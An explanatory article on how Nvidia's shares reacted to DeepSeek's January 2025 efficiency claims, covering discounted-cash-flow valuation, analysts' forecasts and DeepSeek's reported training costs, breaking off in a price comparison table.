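# Stock-market reactions to AI efficiency announcements

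## The January 2025 sell-off and the companies involved

An efficiency announcement is a public statement that someone can train or run AI of a given quality with less computing, memory or money than people had thought. Such announcements have moved the share prices of companies that supply AI hardware. The largest move came on Monday 27 January 2025, when the American chip designer Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its market value, or roughly $589 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that had just released a strong model and had claimed a few weeks earlier to have trained another for under $6 million. Similar news came in March 2026 with TurboQuant, a memory-saving method from Google, and in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

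### DeepSeek and Nvidia

DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou, China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, became known for running High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models, and the fund financed DeepSeek. In late December 2024, DeepSeek published V3, a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. DeepSeek said it built V3 in two months for less than $6 million, using Nvidia's reduced-capability H800 chips, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

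On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released a second model, R1, built on V3 and trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. McKenna (2025) wrote in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* that DeepSeek's own report showed R1 matching or beating o1, the reasoning model of the American lab OpenAI, on several important tests. By the weekend of 25 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken OpenAI's ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

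The DeepSeek models are more accurately described as open-weight, though newspapers called them open source. DeepSeek published the weights, which are the numbers in a model that are set during training, so anyone with enough hardware could download R1 and run it without paying the lab. OpenAI kept the weights of o1 private and sold access to the model. Outsiders could test how good R1 was, but they could not work out from the weights how much its training had cost.

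Nvidia, a California company, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. Computer games need this to produce images, and AI needs it on a far larger scale. Chips that do this work for AI are called accelerators. Nvidia dominates the American market for accelerators in data centres, where Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon spend billions of dollars on them. Nvidia's shares rose by 239 per cent in 2023 and 171 per cent in 2024, a ninefold rise over the two years, and in the week before the sell-off it passed Apple to become the most valuable listed company in the world. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026), so the rest of the business could not make up the difference if data-centre orders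 stopped.

### From a lab's costs to Nvidia's orders

DeepSeek competes with OpenAI and Meta, not Nvidia, although some reports on the day attributed the fall in Nvidia's shares to competition between the two companies. DeepSeek sells no chips, and it trained its models on Nvidia's. A cheap Chinese model could hurt Nvidia only indirectly, by changing what buyers of accelerators did next.

AI labs use accelerators for training and inference. In training, a lab repeatedly runs text through a model and adjusts its weights until the output is good. In inference, it runs the finished model to answer requests. The lab pays for training before it has a model to sell, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users. Both kinds of work are measured in accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator running for one hour. In a hypothetical example, a training run that uses 20,000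 accelerators for 50 days takes 24 million accelerator-hours and costs $48 million at a rent of $2 an hour. If a new method needs only a quarter of the computation, training the same model costs $12 million, and 5,000 accelerators can finish it in 50 days.

A cost curve shows how a firm's costs vary with what it produces. An AI lab's output may be measured by quantity, such as the number of requests it answers, or by the quality of its model. A better method lowers the whole curve, so the lab in the example can now build the old model for $12 million or spend the original $48 million on a better one. Investors who believe an efficiency announcement learn that the curve is lower than they had thought, but not which option labs will choose, and Nvidia's sales depend on that choice.

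Many labs rent their accelerators from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which build data centres and fill them with chips. Meta builds its own data centres and uses them for its own models. Spending on data centres and chips is capital expenditure, money spent on assets that a firm will use for years, and in January 2025 it was growing fast. On Friday 24 January, the last trading day before the sell-off, Meta said it would raise capital expenditure on AI by about half, to as much as $65 billion for the year, and its shares rose to a record high. In the same week OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres in the United States. It was to start with $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*, and McKenna put the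 total at $500 billion.

Because accelerators last for years, Nvidia's sales depend much more on how many its customers add than on how many they already run. Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 and wants 130,000 next year. Leaving replacements aside, it orders 30,000. If it learns of a cheaper method and decides that 117,000 will be enough, its target falls by 10 per cent, but its order falls by 43 per cent, to 17,000. A small change in investors' forecasts of computing needs can therefore justify a large change in their forecasts of Nvidia's orders.

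DeepSeek could also hurt Nvidia even if AI labs wanted as much computing as before. When anyone can download a model nearly as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI has to charge less for its own. It then has less money to pay cloud companies, whose shareholders become less willing to finance new data centres. Bloomberg described a similar worry, that big American companies had put too much money into AI and that investors might stop rewarding those that earned too little on it. In Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), David Morrison, an analyst at the broker Trade Nation, similarly said that cheap Chinese models had forced investors to reconsider both capital expenditure and valuations.

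Cheaper AI may also raise Nvidia's sales. Lower prices attract users, every user needs inference, and a model like R1, which reasons at length before it answers, uses more computing per request than one that answers at once. Nvidia made this argument in its public response on 27 January. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) quotes the company calling R1 a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling", the practice of improving a model's answers by using more computing when it answers. The company added that inference needs large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. It had an obvious interest in this argument, though the mechanism is real. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly AI use responds to price.

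### 27 and 28 January 2025

Share prices fell sharply a week after R1's release. Nvidia closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January, according to Athrappully (2025), and on Monday it fell by 17 per cent, its worst day since 16 March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic. The table compares its closing prices with those of three American share indices. The S&P 500 covers 500 large companies, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average covers thirty. The Nasdaq composite covers the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, many of them in technology.

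| | Friday 24 January | Monday 27 January | Tuesday 28 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $142.62 | $118.42 (−17.0%) | $128.86 (+8.8%) |
| S&P 500 | 6,101.24 | 6,012.28 (−1.5%) | 6,067.70 (+0.9%) |
| Nasdaq composite | 19,954.30 | 19,341.83 (−3.1%) | +2.0% |
| Dow Jones | 44,424.25 | 44,713.58 (+0.7%) | +0.3% |

Sources differ slightly on Nvidia's closing price on Monday. NBC DFW reported $118.58, a fall of 16.86 per cent, which corresponds to a loss of $589 billion in market value. The table uses $118.42, calculated from *Stock Market Update* (2025), a daily summary by the news service Briefing.com, which reported that Nvidia rose $10.44 on Tuesday to $128.86. That price corresponds to a loss of $593 billion, the figure in Bloomberg's *Microsoft's $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). Dividing either loss by the matching fall per share gives about 24.5 billion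 shares, so the losses differ only because the closing prices do. The lower price is better because Tuesday's published gain starts from it. For the loss, $589 billion is the figure Bloomberg gave on the day and the one most people quote, and it differs from the other by less than one per cent.

Nvidia also held the previous record for a one-day loss in market value. In September 2024 its shares fell by 9 per cent and it lost about $279 billion, more than Meta's $232 billion in 2022 or Apple's $182 billion in 2020. The January 2025 loss was a record in large part because of Nvidia's size. The company was worth about $3.5 trillion on the Friday before the sell-off, whereas Broadcom, another American chip maker, also fell by 17 per cent on the Monday and lost $200 billion. Still, Nvidia's percentage fall was nearly double the one in September, and companies that large seldom lose a sixth of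 their value in a day. According to the Milwaukee Independent, Nvidia was worth about $2.9 trillion afterwards, which left it third behind Apple and Microsoft. A year later its loss was still the largest on record, and the second largest was Microsoft's $357 billion on 29 January 2026.

The S&P 500 fell by 1.5 per cent on the Monday and the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on that exchange, by nearly 3 per cent. Both give more weight to more valuable companies, so Nvidia's own fall accounted for part of theirs. The selling was concentrated in AI-related shares. Within the S&P 500, technology companies fell by 5.6 per cent, their worst day since September 2020, whereas the Dow Jones rose and shares outside AI-related industries held up much better, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025). That pattern makes other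 explanations unlikely. President Trump had threatened Colombia with tariffs on the Sunday, and the American and European central banks were to decide on interest rates later in the week. But worry over trade or interest rates would have weighed on companies well beyond AI, and would hardly have cut Nvidia's share price by a sixth while the Dow rose.

Nvidia rose by 8.8 per cent on Tuesday, recovering 43 per cent of Monday's loss and ending the day almost 10 per cent below Friday's close. A full recovery would have taken a 20 per cent rise, because the shares were starting from a lower price. The S&P 500 made up more than half of its drop, according to ClickOrlando's *Stock market today* (2025). Patrick O'Hare of Briefing.com thought the rally probably reflected a growing belief that Monday's selling had been overdone, according to Inquirer's *Nvidia, US stocks close higher after Chinese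 AI shock*.

Nvidia disclosed no change in its business over those two days. Its statement on the Monday, as reported by Bloomberg, mentioned no lost orders or changes to its forecasts. The latest news from its customers was positive, as Meta had raised its budget the Friday before. The $589 billion that Nvidia lost in market value was nine times the most that Meta planned to spend in the whole of 2025, on chips and everything else. Analysts disagreed about what DeepSeek meant for chip sales. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies warned that it might disrupt a business model that relied on high-end chips and extensive computing power. Those at Cantor, another American bank, reported "fears of peak spending on GPUs" among investors, called that view about as far from the truth as it could be, and told clients to buy Nvidia. Dan Ives of the broker Wedbush, a well-known optimist about technology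 shares, gave clients much the same advice.

Nvidia's share price fell because investors lowered their expectations of its sales in later years. They did so five trading days after the model came out, based on a lab's account of its own costs. By the next evening, the shares had recovered less than half of the loss.

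## How expected profits become a share price

A share is a claim on the cash a company will earn for as long as it exists. Investors who expect Nvidia to sell fewer accelerators in 2028 or 2030 therefore have a reason to pay less for its shares today, even if this year's orders have not changed. How much less depends on how they convert future cash flows into a present value. For a fast-growing company, a modest cut to the later forecasts can justify a fall as large as Nvidia's.

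### Present value and the discounted-cash-flow formula

Present value is what a future sum is worth today. If investors can earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere at similar risk, $100 due in a year is worth $90.91 now, because $90.91 invested at 10 per cent grows to $100 in that time. The same $100 is worth $82.64 if due in two years and $38.55 if due in ten. The 10 per cent is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require, which is higher for riskier companies.

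A discounted-cash-flow valuation applies this conversion to each year's cash flow and adds up the results. Cash flow here means the cash left for a company's owners after costs, taxes and the investment needed for growth. Because valuers can't forecast every year indefinitely, they forecast each year separately for a limited growth period and assume a constant growth rate after that. The terminal value is the value of all cash flows after the growth period.

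V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + T/(1 + r)ⁿ

T = Cₙ × (1 + g)/(r − g)

V is the value today. C₁ is the cash flow investors expect next year, C₂ is the one they expect the year after, and n is the last year of the growth period. The discount rate, r, is written as a fraction, so 10 per cent is 0.10. T is the terminal value as of year n, so the formula discounts it by n years as well. The yearly growth rate of cash flows after year n is g.

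The expression for T follows from what a buyer in year n would earn. The next cash flow, Cₙ × (1 + g), gives a yearly return of r − g on the price T. The value of the holding also rises by g a year, in step with the cash flows, so the total return is r, which is what investors require. The expression works only if g is smaller than r. Valuers keep g close to the growth rate of the whole economy, because a company that grew faster forever would eventually outgrow it. *How many GPUs are markets expecting*, which works back from Nvidia's share price to its chip sales, gives 2 to 4 per cent as the typical range for g.

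Dividing the value of a company by its number of shares gives a value per share. (Valuers also adjust for debt and spare cash, but Nvidia has little debt.) In his lecture slides *AI's Winners, Losers and Wannabes*, Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, concludes from the formula that anything that affects neither the expected cash flows nor their risk cannot affect value. He also separates value from price. A trader who thinks Nvidia is worth less than its price may still buy it, expecting the price to keep rising. The formula therefore explains share prices only to the extent that investors trade on forecasts of cash flows.

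### A worked example

In this example, a company will produce a cash flow of 100 next year. The cash flow then grows by 30 per cent a year for five years, reaching 371.3 in year 6, and by 4 per cent a year for ever after that. The discount rate is 10 per cent. In the formula, n is 6, and the terminal value is 371.3 × 1.04/(0.10 − 0.04), or 6,436. Discounted over six years, that is worth 3,633 today. The table shows the full calculation, and the same calculation for a company whose cash flow grows by 25 per cent a year over those five years.

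| Year | Cash flow, 30% growth | Present value | Cash flow, 25% growth | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 130.0 | 107.4 | 125.0 | 103.3 |
| 3 | 169.0 | 127.0 | 156.3 | 117.4 |
| 4 | 219.7 | 150.1 | 195.3 | 133.4 |
| 5 | 285.6 | 177.3 | 244.1 | 151.6 |
| 6 | 371.3 | 209.6 | 305.2 | 172.3 |
| Terminal value | 6,435.7 | 3,632.8 | 5,289.7 | 2,985.9 |
| Total | | 4,495 | | 3,755 |

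At 30 per cent growth the company is worth about 4,495, and about 81 per cent of that comes from the terminal value. Next year's cash flow contributes 91, or 2 per cent. If the company lost all of that cash flow but later years were unaffected, its shares should fall by only 2 per cent. A bad year for orders would do little to justify a fall like Nvidia's unless investors expected the damage to last.

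Cutting forecast growth to 25 per cent does not change next year's cash flow, but it lowers the value to about 3,755, a fall of 16.5 per cent. Nvidia's share price fell by 17.0 per cent. Cash flow is only 4 per cent lower in year 2, but the gap widens each year and reaches 18 per cent in year 6. Every later cash flow grows from that lower level, so the terminal value also drops by 18 per cent, which accounts for 647 of the 740 lost.

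These figures are invented and the formula is a simplification. They show that an investor in January 2025 could value Nvidia's shares lower while still expecting the company to grow very fast for five years, just slightly less fast than had seemed likely on Friday.

The choice of g matters almost as much. If long-run growth is 2 per cent instead of 4, and everything else is as in the first case, the company is worth about 3,535, a fifth less. Both growth rates are within the typical range, so two careful valuers who agree about the next six years can differ on the company's value by a larger percentage than Nvidia's shares fell on the day.

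### Fast and slow growers

A slower-growing company might have the same cash flow of 100 next year but grow by only 6 per cent a year for five years, and then by 4 per cent. At the same discount rate it is worth about 1,808. If investors cut their five-year growth forecast from 6 per cent to 5, the same one-sixth cut they made for the fast grower, its value falls to 1,736. This is a fall of 4 per cent, a quarter of the fast grower's percentage loss.

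The comparison depends on cutting both growth rates in the same proportion. If investors also cut the slow grower's expected growth by five percentage points, from 6 per cent a year to 1, its value would fall by 18.5 per cent, slightly more than the fast grower's. A point of growth matters about as much to either company. Fast growers are more sensitive in practice because investors' forecasts for them are more likely to be wrong by several points. Few events in a single weekend could take five points off an electricity supplier's growth, but forecasts of 25 and 30 per cent are both ordinary for an AI chip maker.

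A company that grows by 4 per cent from the start, with the same cash flow next year, is worth 1,667. If investors decided that neither company would ever grow by more than 4 per cent, the fast grower would lose 63 per cent of its value and the slow grower 8 per cent. Nvidia was much like the fast grower, because most of what its investors had paid for was growth that had not yet happened. Its revenue growth was already slowing. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia shares no longer bulletproof as DeepSeek fears linger* (2025), analysts expected Nvidia's next results to show revenue 73 per cent higher than a year earlier, compared with growth of 94 per cent in the previous quarter and 265 per cent a year before. Investors had to guess how much further growth would slow, and over how many years.

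### Cash-flow news and discount-rate news

A company's value depends only on its expected cash flows and the discount rate, so it changes when investors learn something about its future cash flows or change the return they require. Economists call these cash-flow news and discount-rate news. An efficiency announcement could reduce Nvidia's expected cash flows by lowering its expected sales or profit margins, or by shortening the time investors expect its dominance to last.

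If labs need fewer accelerators for the same work and do not use the saving to do more, Nvidia's sales grow more slowly, as in the cut from 30 to 25 per cent. Margins, the share of sales that a company keeps after its costs, could fall even if sales did not. DeepSeek had trained its models without Nvidia's best chips, and customers who learn that they can manage with simpler ones can bargain harder. Suppose the company in the example was expected to keep 50 cents of every dollar of sales as cash, but is now expected to keep only 40 from year 7. Its expected cash flows from then on fall by 20 per cent, and its value falls by 16 per cent.

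Dominance matters because the length of a company's growth period depends on the strength and sustainability of its competitive advantages, according to another set of Damodaran's slides. The Economist's *Nvidia is in danger of losing its monopoly-like margins* argued that Nvidia's market share and margins were bound to fall, "perhaps sooner than investors had thought" before DeepSeek. It also said that customers stay with Nvidia chiefly because of its CUDA software, which AI developers use widely, and the networking equipment that connects its chips. If fast growth in the example ends after four years instead of five, the value drops by 17 per cent.

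Discount-rate news changes a share's value without changing expected cash flows. The discount rate may rise because interest rates on government bonds rise, which makes safe investments more attractive, or because investors demand more compensation for risk. If the discount rate in the example rises from 10 to 11 per cent, the value falls by nearly 16 per cent.

| Change to the first case | Value | Fall |
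|---|---|---|
| None | 4,495 | |
| Growth of 25% a year instead of 30% | 3,755 | 16.5% |
| Cash flows 20% lower from year 7 | 3,769 | 16.2% |
| Fast growth for four years instead of five | 3,727 | 17.1% |
| Discount rate of 11% instead of 10% | 3,781 | 15.9% |

Several small revisions together lower the value much more. Growth of 25 per cent combined with a discount rate of 11 per cent gives a value of about 3,167, which is 30 per cent lower. Thirty per cent of the $3.5 trillion that Nvidia was worth on the Friday before the sell-off is about a trillion dollars. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* also argued that week that small changes to the growth and discount rates in such a model can easily take a trillion dollars off Nvidia's value.

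The return that someone can expect from buying after a fall depends on what caused it. Someone who pays 3,781 because the discount rate has risen can expect as much cash as before, and so a return of 11 per cent a year instead of 10. Someone who pays 3,755 after the cut in growth can expect only the usual 10 per cent, because the price has fallen in line with the expected cash. Nvidia's shares therefore became a better investment on the Monday if DeepSeek had merely made investors nervous, but not if it had only reduced the cash that Nvidia would earn.

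The kind of news that moved a share price cannot be identified from that price alone, but other companies' prices can help. Part of the discount rate is common to all companies: the interest rate on government bonds and the general premium for holding shares. A rise in the discount rate from 10 to 11 per cent cuts the slow grower's value by 14.5 per cent, almost as much as the fast grower's. If the common part had risen sharply on 27 January, the Dow Jones would have fallen with Nvidia, but it rose. The remaining explanations for Nvidia's fall are lower expected cash flows or a higher required return for AI companies in particular.

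The second possibility is harder to rule out. In finance theory, investors require a higher return only for risks they cannot spread by holding many different shares, and the risk that labs will need fewer chips is mostly one they can spread. In principle, a valuer should account for this risk by lowering the expected cash flow, which is an average over good and bad outcomes. But some investors may have demanded a higher return anyway because the company had begun to look less safe.

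### Morningstar and Damodaran on Nvidia

Morningstar, an American investment research company, publishes a fair value for every share its analysts follow, based on discounted cash flows. Its estimate for Nvidia was $130 before the sell-off, and its analyst Brian Colello (2025) kept it there on 28 January in the research note *Nvidia*. By that estimate, the shares were 10 per cent too expensive at Friday's close and 9 per cent too cheap at Monday's.

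Colello doubted that cloud companies and AI labs would pause their plans, although he called this a risk worth watching. He thought demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, so companies would keep buying all they could get. He had also long expected smaller and more efficient models, though not necessarily from China, so his forecasts already allowed for work like DeepSeek's. He kept his uncertainty rating for Nvidia at "Very High".

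His colleague Eric Compton (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Coverage Summary*, reported a day later that Morningstar had kept its fair values for all the affected companies. Many had been trading well above those values, and Morningstar's analysts had struggled to justify the revenue growth needed to support their share prices. Compton acknowledged that risks had increased for companies selling hardware to cloud providers. He wrote that Morningstar would cut its estimates only if it expected AI to become far cheaper while barely improving, leading cloud companies to slash capital expenditure. He thought this scenario unlikely.

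Damodaran changed his estimate because of DeepSeek and published the revision at the end of January in "DeepSeek crashes the AI Party", a post on his blog, Musings on Markets (2025). He warned readers that his knowledge of how AI works was "pedestrian" and disclosed that he still owned some Nvidia shares, a quarter of what he had held two years earlier.

Damodaran starts a valuation with a story about the company and its market, then turns the story into numbers. Before DeepSeek, his story was that AI products would need enormous spending on chips and data centres, and that Nvidia would supply most of the chips. After DeepSeek, he expected the market to split. Some AI products, including most of what consumers had seen so far, would be cheap to build and would sell at low prices against many competitors. Others, mainly for businesses and governments, would still need heavy spending and would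 sell at higher prices. Because fewer products would need large numbers of chips, he cut his forecast for the AI chip market.

| | September 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip market in 2035 | $500 billion | $300 billion |
| Nvidia's share of it | 60% | 60% |
| Nvidia's operating margin | 60% | 60% |
| Discount rate, at first and later | 10.52%, then 8.49% | 11.79%, then 8.50% |
| Value per share | $87 | $78 |
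| Share price at the time | $109 | $123 |

The operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of sales. The discount rate starts high and falls as the company matures. In a June 2023 valuation, Damodaran explained that chip making is cyclical even for its most successful companies, which makes it riskier than the average business.

Damodaran left Nvidia's market share and margin alone, so DeepSeek affects this valuation only through the size of the market. Nvidia's forecast AI sales in 2035 fall from $300 billion to $180 billion, and its operating profit on them falls from $180 billion to $108 billion. In his slides, Damodaran put the AI chip market at $80 billion in 2024. From that starting point, the revision lowers the market's growth over the eleven years from about 18 to about 13 per cent a year, the same five-point cut as in the worked example.

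Damodaran's estimate of Nvidia's value per share fell by only $9, or 10 per cent. He attributed much of the fall to the smaller chip market and the rest to higher interest rates and a higher risk premium across the whole share market. The changes in interest rates and the risk premium were discount-rate news that had built up since September and had little to do with DeepSeek. The revision also included another quarter of Nvidia's results, in which revenue grew by 94 per cent. That growth probably raised the estimate, so the $9 does not cleanly measure how much he thought DeepSeek had reduced Nvidia's value. He thought the shares were overpriced both before and after the sell-off.

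Nvidia has since exceeded both of his forecasts. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, or about $430 billion at a yearly rate, although that includes networking equipment as well as chips. In January 2025 he had expected all chip makers combined to take in $300 billion in 2035.

Morningstar and Damodaran used the same method and had seen the same news, but their valuations of Nvidia differed by $52 a share, more than twice the $24 that the stock lost on the Monday. With a gap that wide, neither valuation can establish whether the 17 per cent fall was too large or too small.

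### Analysts' forecasts after the sell-off

Analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts of a company's revenue and earnings, usually for the next two or three years, and data companies average them into a consensus. If DeepSeek had damaged Nvidia's near-term business, the consensus should have dropped in the weeks after the sell-off.

On 26 February 2025, a month after Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025) reported in *Nvidia's shaken aura of invincibility is set for an earnings test* that the consensus forecast for the company's 2026 net earnings had held steady over the past quarter, and that the revenue forecast had risen by about 2 per cent. Nvidia's largest customers had meanwhile confirmed or raised their capital expenditure plans. That quarter began before DeepSeek released R1, so a small rise in December could have offset a small cut in February, but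 a cut of close to 17 per cent would have shown.

Because earnings forecasts held steady, the fall in the share price lowered the price-earnings multiple, which is the share price divided by expected earnings per share. BNN Bloomberg put the multiple at about 30 on 12 February, compared with a five-year average of more than 40, and by 26 February it was 28. In the worked example, a drop in growth from 30 to 25 per cent likewise lowers the company's value from 45 to about 37.5 times next year's cash flow, which is 100 in both cases.

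A steady consensus is therefore good evidence that investors were not reacting to a loss of orders in 2025, but weak evidence about their forecasts for 2030. Analysts seldom publish forecasts that far ahead, although those later years account for most of the value. Even if analysts had accepted the cut in the example, they would have lowered their forecast for year 2 by only 4 per cent. Analysts also tended to favour the company, and nearly 90 per cent of those Bloomberg followed recommended buying the shares.

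Analysts' forecasts also varied widely around the average. According to S&P Global's *Blackwell progress key to upcoming NVIDIA earnings* (2025), the most pessimistic analyst expected Nvidia's revenue to start falling in fiscal 2027 (roughly calendar 2026), while the most optimistic expected it to triple from its fiscal 2025 level. Sales forecasts for Blackwell, Nvidia's newest chip, ranged from $6 billion to $19 billion for a quarter that had already ended.

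Nvidia's results on 26 February supported the optimists. Quarterly revenue was $39.3 billion, while analysts had expected a little over $38 billion, and the company's forecast for the next quarter was above the consensus. Colello (2025), in *Nvidia Earnings*, still valued the shares at $130. He thought the share price already reflected both Nvidia's potential and the risk of slower spending after 2025.

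Colello later raised the estimate as sales grew. It was $140 on 29 May (Colello, 2025). In November, after a quarter with $57 billion of revenue, another *Nvidia Earnings* note (Colello, 2025) raised it from $225 to $240. In 2026 Morningstar's *This onetime AI market darling is now surprisingly undervalued* gave a value of $280, based on faster AI capital expenditure and revenue growth of 80 per cent in fiscal 2027. Morningstar's estimate had more than doubled since the sell-off, and the DeepSeek news itself had never changed it.

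### Working back from a price to a forecast

Investors do not publish their forecasts for 2030, but anyone can use the formula to work backwards from a share price to the sales needed to justify it. Damodaran did this in the slides *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues* in late 2025, shortly after Nvidia's market capitalisation passed $5 trillion. He used a discount rate of 9 per cent and long-run growth of 4 per cent.

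If Nvidia had already finished its fast growth, its owners would need a cash flow of 5 per cent of $5 trillion, or $250 billion, in the coming year, and about $240 billion in the current one. Damodaran assumed that Nvidia would have to reinvest about 6 per cent of its profit to keep growing, so it would need a profit of about $256 billion. At its recent net margin of 53 per cent, it would need $483 billion of revenue, about 2.6 times its revenue over the previous four quarters.

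The longer Nvidia takes to reach its mature size, the more revenue it needs to justify its current share price. If it takes five years and pays its owners 2 per cent a year in the meantime, the other 7 per cent of their required return has to come from a rising market capitalisation. Nvidia would then have to be worth about $7 trillion after five years, which would require revenue of $678 billion. At the lower market capitalisation of $4.3 trillion, Damodaran calculated that Nvidia needed about $590 billion by 2030, or growth of some 26 per cent a year. He considered that possible and even plausible, but doubted that it was probable, because competition would put pressure on both growth and margins.

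The revenue implied by the share price depends heavily on the profit margin. If Nvidia kept 40 per cent of its revenue as profit instead of 53, the $483 billion would become about $640 billion. The same share price is therefore compatible with very different forecasts of how many chips Nvidia will sell, and one cannot tell from a fall in the price whether investors now expect Nvidia to sell fewer chips or to charge less for them.

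## What DeepSeek said about its costs and what could be checked

The fall in Nvidia's shares goes back to one number: DeepSeek said it had spent less than $6 million to train V3. DeepSeek had published the calculation behind that number and stated what it excluded. Much of the coverage in January 2025 left out both the calculation and the exclusions, so it was easy to mistake $6 million for the whole cost of catching up with the best American labs. An investor who read it that way was using the wrong number to forecast chip sales.

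### The $5.576 million for V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of the final training run as $5.576 million. DeepSeek did not take this figure from its accounts, but calculated it by multiplying the run's 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably paid no such rent.

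Nearly all the hours went on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The research group Epoch AI reconstructed the calculation in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. V3 was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. A cluster of 2,048 H800s needed 3.7 days, or about 180,000 accelerator-hours, per trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.66 million hours for pre-training. The other 4 per cent of the hours went on shorter, later stages. The whole run takes 57 days on 2,048 chips, which fits the two months that DeepSeek reported.

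DeepSeek's dollar figure depends on the assumed rental price, and at $3 per GPU-hour the same run would cost $8.4 million. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit lab, cited DeepSeek's $5.576 million in *Olmo 3* (2025) as an example of how labs usually report costs. The institute preferred to report how many days its own training took, which it thought was more representative, but it also estimated that the run would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

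DeepSeek also wrote that the figure covered only V3's official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model and retrain it to see what that part contributes. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, the researcher Nathan Lambert objected that the numbers people were citing were not yet true. He later added a note that he mostly meant the public's reading of them, since DeepSeek itself had said they were incomplete.

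### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The R1 paper of January 2025 gave no cost for this stage. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because a figure would have shown that the company had more chips than people believed. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, DeepSeek had published a training cost only for V3.

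Epoch AI estimated the missing cost from details in the paper. It multiplied the number of training steps, about 8,000, by the number of questions per step, the number of answers per question, the average length of an answer and the number of arithmetic operations per token. The paper did not give the number of questions or answers, so Epoch AI took both from DeepSeek's earlier work. Its estimate was about $1 million, which it considered as likely to be too high as too low.

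That figure was too high. On 17 September 2025, Nature published the peer-reviewed account of R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and its supplementary information gives a total training cost of $294,000. The lab's updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks down that total, again at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
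|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental first version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1. The reported cost leaves out V3, the starting point for both models, and some preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips. The figure is low, but another Chinese lab, MiniMax, has since reported a similar one. Reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $530,000, according to a table of disclosed training costs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

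Some headlines again presented part of the cost as the total, including CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 was in addition to about $6 million for V3. DeepSeek's figures for the two add up to $5.87 million.

### Research, hardware and prices

Both figures are the cost of final training runs only. Coverage of DeepSeek tended to confuse them with the company's total research spending, the purchase price of its chips, and the prices it charged users.

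DeepSeek's research spending has to cover salaries, failed runs and every experiment that led to V3. Patel and colleagues cited multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek method that cuts the memory a model needs for each request by about 93 per cent. A team spent several months developing it, and the $5.576 million does not include the cost of that work. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and reported that the company allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. They did not estimate total research spending, and it cannot be worked out from DeepSeek's figures.

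They believed that DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. They estimated that DeepSeek's total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million.

None of this contradicts the $5.576 million. A lab can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one run, while the rest can be used to serve users, run experiments or, in High-Flyer's case, trade shares. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, put the cost of 50,000 such chips at about $1 billion. At $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would have cost about $41 million, seven times the reported cost of the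 run. Two months' rent is much less than the purchase price because the owner still has the chips afterwards. Chip purchases matter more to Nvidia's shareholders than the rental cost of one run.

The price to users was the most visible of these amounts. Developers who use a model through an application programming interface (API) pay by the token, at a higher rate for the text they get back than for the text they send. The table compares the rates DeepSeek (2025) announced for R1 on 20 January with those on OpenAI's *o1* page.

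| Price per million tokens | R1 | o1 | o1 price ÷ R1 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.55 | $15.00 | 27 |
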